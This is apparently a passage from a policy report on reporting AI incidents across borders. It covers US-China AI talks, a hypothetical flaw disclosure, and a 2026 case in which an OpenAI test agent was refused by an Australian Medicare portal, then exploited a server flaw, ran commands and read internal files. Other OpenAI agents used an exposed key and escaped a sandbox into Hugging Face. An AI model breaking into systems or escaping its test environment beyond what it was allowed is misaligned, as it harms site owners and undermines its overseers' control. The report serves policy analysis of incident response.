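| May, Beijing | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Most of its topics |
| 23–25 September, Washington | Another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | What the guardrails are |
| 27 November | The date set for the next exchange | What came of it |

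The September agreement is the best documented, because both sides published it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the dialogue and the incident channel on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the White House and the Chinese government. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government kept "AI", although the White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also planned to speed up work on military crisis communications.

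The United States and China have not explained how the incident channel will work. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash. The two governments also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

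In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo gives the likely steps for setting it up:

1. Each government requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each appoints technical staff, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute.

Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A dangerous flaw that nobody has used yet would not meet Chan's threshold.

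The November summit produced broader promises. On 20 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced the joint guardrails the same day but gave no details. The Chinese account of the summit also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, days after Washington had tightened restrictions on chip technology, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A similar promise on nuclear weapons in 2024 led to little else.

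The next exchange was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report by Taiwan's United Daily News. It describes an earlier round in September under Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, whereas Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks the first. Neither government appears to have published results by early December. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would be a practical start, and less sensitive than exchanging the tests themselves.

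### Open-source AI on the agenda

The published agreements do not mention open-source software or open-weight models. The subject came up indirectly in May, when Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In September he listed uncontrollable agents and the spread of hacking abilities among possible topics, Yeni Şafak reported. Criminals can download published weights as easily as anyone else, so if the two governments were serious about keeping advanced models from non-state actors, they would eventually have to discuss which weights companies may publish.

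Bessent did not sound ready for that discussion after the Shenzhen summit. He warned that foreign models, "predominantly Chinese", were dangerous and that any AI-based attack comes from them, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). He exaggerated, since the attacker who broke into South Korean banks also used Anthropic's Claude Code. He proposed that American laboratories defend against the threat by staying ahead, which leaves little for China to negotiate about, even though Chinese companies publish most of the models that worry him.

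### One flaw and six ways to report it

Suppose CNCERT's engineers discover that a single specially written message gives an attacker full control of a popular open-source agent. Chinese and American hospitals use the agent, and nobody seems to be exploiting the flaw yet. CNCERT wants American hospitals to be safe before the details become public.

CNCERT should tell the agent's developers first, since they can release an official fix. China's rules on software flaws allow this but restrict sharing with other foreign bodies, so CNCERT might need the industry ministry's consent to contact CISA. With that consent, it would have several options. The entries below are estimates, except for the six days the OpenClaw alert took to reach Thailand.

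| Channel | Time until CISA knows | Confidentiality | Would CISA believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers, who publish a fix | Days or weeks | Good until publication | Yes, because it can examine the fix |
| An encrypted message to a FIRST contact | Minutes to a day | Good | Probably, after testing the claim |
| APCERT, through Japan | A day or two | Weaker, as another government reads it | More readily, if Japan has tested it |
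| The UN directory, if both countries have named contacts | Hours to days | Depends on who opens it | Probably, once it reaches technical staff |
| The US-China AI incident channel | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on relations that week |
| A public alert | Hours to six days | None | Probably, but attackers read it too |

FIRST looks like the best way to reach CISA quickly. A message through the new AI channel might carry more political weight, but officials would first have to decide whether a flaw nobody has exploited yet counts as an "incident". If CNCERT doubts that CISA would open an attachment from China, it could consider the Japanese route, but it would have to mark the message to allow the Japanese team to pass it on.

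Because the agent is open source, CISA can test the reported attack itself, so the US-China rivalry is less of an obstacle to believing the report. CISA can install the same version on an isolated machine, send the agent the message and see whether the attack works. It could not run this test on a closed Chinese service.

The harder decision for CNCERT is how much to reveal. A working demonstration of the flaw would be convincing, but CISA could share it with the NSA, which might use the flaw before the hospitals have fixed it. CNCERT could instead send only a recommendation to disconnect the agent until Tuesday. This would reveal much less, but CISA would have nothing to test and would be asking hospitals to switch off a useful system on a rival's word. CISA might also wonder how long Chinese intelligence had known about the flaw. The sharing label can't resolve these problems because it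 relies on the recipient's good faith.

The choice changes if the harm has already happened. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital in Ohio. CISA can establish from the logs which commands the agent ran, but it may not be able to tell whether somebody intended the attack. CNCERT's assurance that it was an accident would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

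The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A senior official on the AI incident channel could do more than a response team, for instance by ordering the company to stop its agents and hand over its records while the Americans watched the traffic stop. The two countries would have to decide beforehand who may give such an order outside working hours.

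## The Medicare portal breach and proposals for reporting AI incidents across borders

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. Australia and the United States are allies whose security agencies write joint guidance on AI agents, but the Australian government learned of the break-in only in September, from an email OpenAI sent to a public mailbox.

### What the agent did

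OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, gives most of the details of what happened next:

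1. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed.
2. It turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for Australia's public health insurance programme. The site refused some of its requests.
3. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or a password.
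4. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed the files on the server, and created a small test file.

When the government announced the breach, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal contains no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The system was old, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". A human attacker could probably have found the same vulnerability.

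OpenAI's models also visited other Australian sites, which Marles at first described as "entirely normal" activity. But OpenAI later reported that its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system of the Victorian health department. OpenAI could not say how much of the information in that system the department meant to be accessible. In New South Wales, a model obtained configuration details and logs from a crime statistics site, along with the public figures. OpenAI found no sign that its models had read any individual's records on these sites.

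### Who knew, and when

The table uses Australian dates. Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles, and the breach does not come up | OpenAI |
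| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI, as nobody reads the email that day |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the mailbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australia's signals intelligence agency |
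| 19 September | News reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | The government's leaders |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | Everyone |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article based on Guardian Australia's reporting, is the source for the September meeting, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* is the source for the message to ASD.

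News of the Medicare portal breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to write to Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. A law requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have saved about 28 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to report.

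OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach only because another break-in prompted it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. In that incident, in July, its agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI lost some of the remaining time by writing to a mailbox where members of the public report security holes. It also described the matter as a "security vulnerability", so staff had little reason to treat the message differently from the other tips in the inbox. Calling the Australian incident number in the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents would probably have worked better.

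The email was also wrong or incomplete about credentials. OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing any, but in the statement that IT-Online reported at the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords, so whoever sends an early report has to correct any errors quickly.

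### What the company and the prime minister said

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and that the way it did so was also unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published four days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI apologised for the break-in and its handling of it.

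Kwon gave a fuller explanation to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, but had learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This is more worrying than the delay, because the next agent to get into a government server may belong to someone who does not report it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that Albanese had already promised to investigate why government systems missed the intrusion.

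By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended. It was using around 7,000 graphics processors to search 50 petabytes of records for more incidents, which cost over $500,000 a day. Australia was one of many places affected, and it learned of its case through a search that only OpenAI could carry out.

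The tabled messages show that government staff also feared OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A notification law therefore also has to settle who may tell the public, and when. An early announcement would help other governments with similar portals, but it would help attackers too until the vulnerability is fixed.

### The rules Australia proposed

AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about such break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government would legislate this duty. The bill is due in 2027.

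The law would cover "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in Australia. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they would have to do six things:

- keep up security controls while they develop and run their models
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent experts evaluate the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
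- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt when standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" (quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), and the AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models. The government has not yet defined "rapidly" or said how it will decide which models count as frontier AI.

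It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. The review itself remains secret, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three recommendations that bear on reporting:

- The government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.
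- It should explore ways to support reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for AI developers and others who come forward.
- It should consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

The second and third of these are in tension. If a developer's agent gets past a hospital's login page and stops there by itself, the hospital would want to know, but the developer's lawyers might see the report as evidence for a prosecution. The review points to Australia's existing "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government may use information a company gives it about a cyber incident. Britain's NCSC similarly declines to pass companies' reports to the data protection regulator. Piper Alderman noticed that the government's announcement of the new law did not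 mention such protections, so it is unclear whether the bill will include them.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the leaders of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he argues that the companies are so rich that fines hardly affect them. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal breach. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

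The best design would probably protect prompt and honest reports while punishing concealment. OpenAI's conduct would be hard to judge under such rules, because the company reported voluntarily but four weeks after learning of the incident.

A British parliamentary committee identified similar problems a week later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the need for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". These safeguards matter for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after an incident.

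### The same break-in by a self-hosted agent

Suppose a pharmacist in Lisbon asks OpenClaw the question about skin medicines, and the agent gets into the portal in the same way.

| | OpenAI's test agent | OpenClaw with a commercial model | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a record of the commands | OpenAI | The pharmacist and, at least for a time, the model's provider | The pharmacist |
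| Who might look at it | OpenAI's security team | The provider, if something looks suspicious | Probably nobody |
| Who could warn Australia | OpenAI | The provider or the pharmacist | The pharmacist |
| Who could stop the agent | OpenAI | The pharmacist, or the provider by blocking the account | The pharmacist |

The pharmacist receives a figure for spending on skin creams and has no reason to read the transcript on their computer. Even if they read it, they might not recognise the third step as a break-in. If they did, they would have to decide whether to tell a foreign government about a possible crime, with nobody to advise them.

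Australia's planned law would not help, because the pharmacist is not a frontier AI company. The OpenClaw Foundation is not obviously one either, since it publishes an agent and lets the user choose the model. The EU's reporting duties apply to manufacturers. An open-weight developer such as Moonshot might count as a frontier AI company, but it is debatable whether it "operates" in Australia just because Australians download its files. Even if it did, it could not report the incident, because it would never see what the pharmacist's copy had done.

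The foundation could not repeat OpenAI's search of old records because its records are scattered across users' machines. But it could change OpenClaw to pause and tell the user when a website has refused a request and the model proposes another way in. The program could also offer to prepare a short report for the user's national response team. Anyone could remove these features from a fork, but most people who have an accident with an agent are not trying to hide it.

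Without such a report, the Australians would have to notice the intrusion themselves. They could then trace it to an internet address in Portugal and ask the Portuguese response team for help. That team would need the internet provider to identify the customer. This process has existed for decades and works for any kind of software, but it depends on Services Australia spotting a strange command in its server logs, which it did not do in June. Spending money on monitoring those logs would help against both OpenAI's agents and the pharmacist's.

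### Common forms and voluntary reports

In February 2025 the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose incident monitor covered OpenClaw in China, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, including what happened, who was harmed and what kind of system was involved. Governments can build these into their own rules, which would make reports from different countries comparable. The framework doesn't require anyone to report incidents, and it leaves the protection of people who do to national law.

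The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which a system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. Harm includes injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The Medicare breach may not have been an incident under this definition, since an agent read some internal files on a statistics server and no patient suffered. A country that required reports only of incidents might not have received one, which is a good reason for the Australian review's interest in near misses.

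The format suits software without a company reasonably well. A journalist or the victim could describe the pharmacist's case and leave the developer's part incomplete, though someone would first have to discover the case.

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). All ten are voluntary, so they would not have compelled OpenAI to write to Australia a day earlier. A company that already has a security team can add them to its plans for ordinary break-ins, but they are less likely to reach someone who installed an agent at home.

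The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, to pass warnings about AI threats between critical infrastructure sectors. Similar centres already exist for individual industries, such as water utilities. Such a centre can spread news of an attack among its members in hours, but the plan was for American infrastructure and did not include foreign agencies. Home users would not be members either, so they could not report incidents through it.

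Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase came closer to covering self-hosted agents in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They proposed that the United States require organisations to report certain incidents, let people with relevant knowledge report others voluntarily, and accept reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They modelled this on reporting systems in fields such as aviation and health care, and also called for an independent agency to investigate incidents.

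| System | Who would report | To whom | Could it cover the pharmacist's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's planned law | Frontier AI companies | The Australian government | No |
| The OECD framework | Whoever national rules specify | A body in each country | Yes, if someone discovers the incident |
| The planned American sharing centre | Infrastructure operators and agencies | The centre and its members | Only if it attacked a member |
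| The hybrid proposal | Organisations, individuals and the public | American authorities | Yes, through a report from the public |

Reports from the public take work to sort, because many would describe chatbots that gave silly answers or computers that crashed for unrelated reasons. Services Australia's mailbox was a small example of a public reporting channel, open to everybody and checked by staff once a day. A national system that received thousands of reports would need a quicker way to find the one about a server that accepts commands from strangers.

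### The G7 statement of October 2026

None of these systems would by itself send a report from one government to another. The digital ministers of the G7 countries discussed that problem online on 20 October 2026, under France's presidency. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article based on the Japanese government's provisional translation, the chair's statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by criminals or hostile states, for instance in cyberattacks or the development of chemical weapons. The Medicare breach belongs to the first group.

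The chair called for a coordinated approach to identifying and understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. The G7 would draw on existing organisations rather than create a new one, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. The statement names the network of AI institutes, several standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023.

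Developers use the Hiroshima framework to describe, voluntarily and in public, how they follow an international code of conduct. Nineteen organisations had answered by April 2025, and 31 had answered the second version by October 2026. A government can learn from the answers how a company says it manages risk, but it can't learn about a recent incident, such as the company's agent getting into a health portal.

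The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group, which could coordinate the G7's work when something serious happens quickly. They did not set it up. The case for it is that the G7 already has four separate groups with a claim to the subject:

- digital and technology officials
- the national cybersecurity agencies, which wrote the list of AI components
- cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators
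- a cyber group under the foreign ministers

An agent that broke into a bank in another country could concern all four at once, and each might wait for another to act. A high-level group could at least decide who calls whom. It would be less useful for spotting incidents, since ministers know only what companies and agencies tell them. It would also leave out most of the world, including Australia. India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea joined the October meeting, but only for the other agenda item, protecting young people online.

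### A duty between governments

A treaty could go further and oblige governments to warn each other. One precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which countries agreed in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. Under the convention, a country where an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border must notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

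A similar treaty would have required the United States to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. But the US government could have done so only after OpenAI told it, so the treaty would also need a national law requiring companies to report incidents by a deadline to a named office that is staffed day and night. The planned US-China incident channel has the same gap.

The comparison is weaker for self-hosted agents. A nuclear plant has an operator and a fixed address, and neighbouring countries can measure radiation themselves. Portugal's government could not report the pharmacist's agent, because it would not know the agent existed. A treaty covering such cases would have to require the victim's country to report too. Once Australia found the hole in its portal, it would have to tell other governments how the agent got in, so they could check their own statistics servers before another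 agent tried the same thing.
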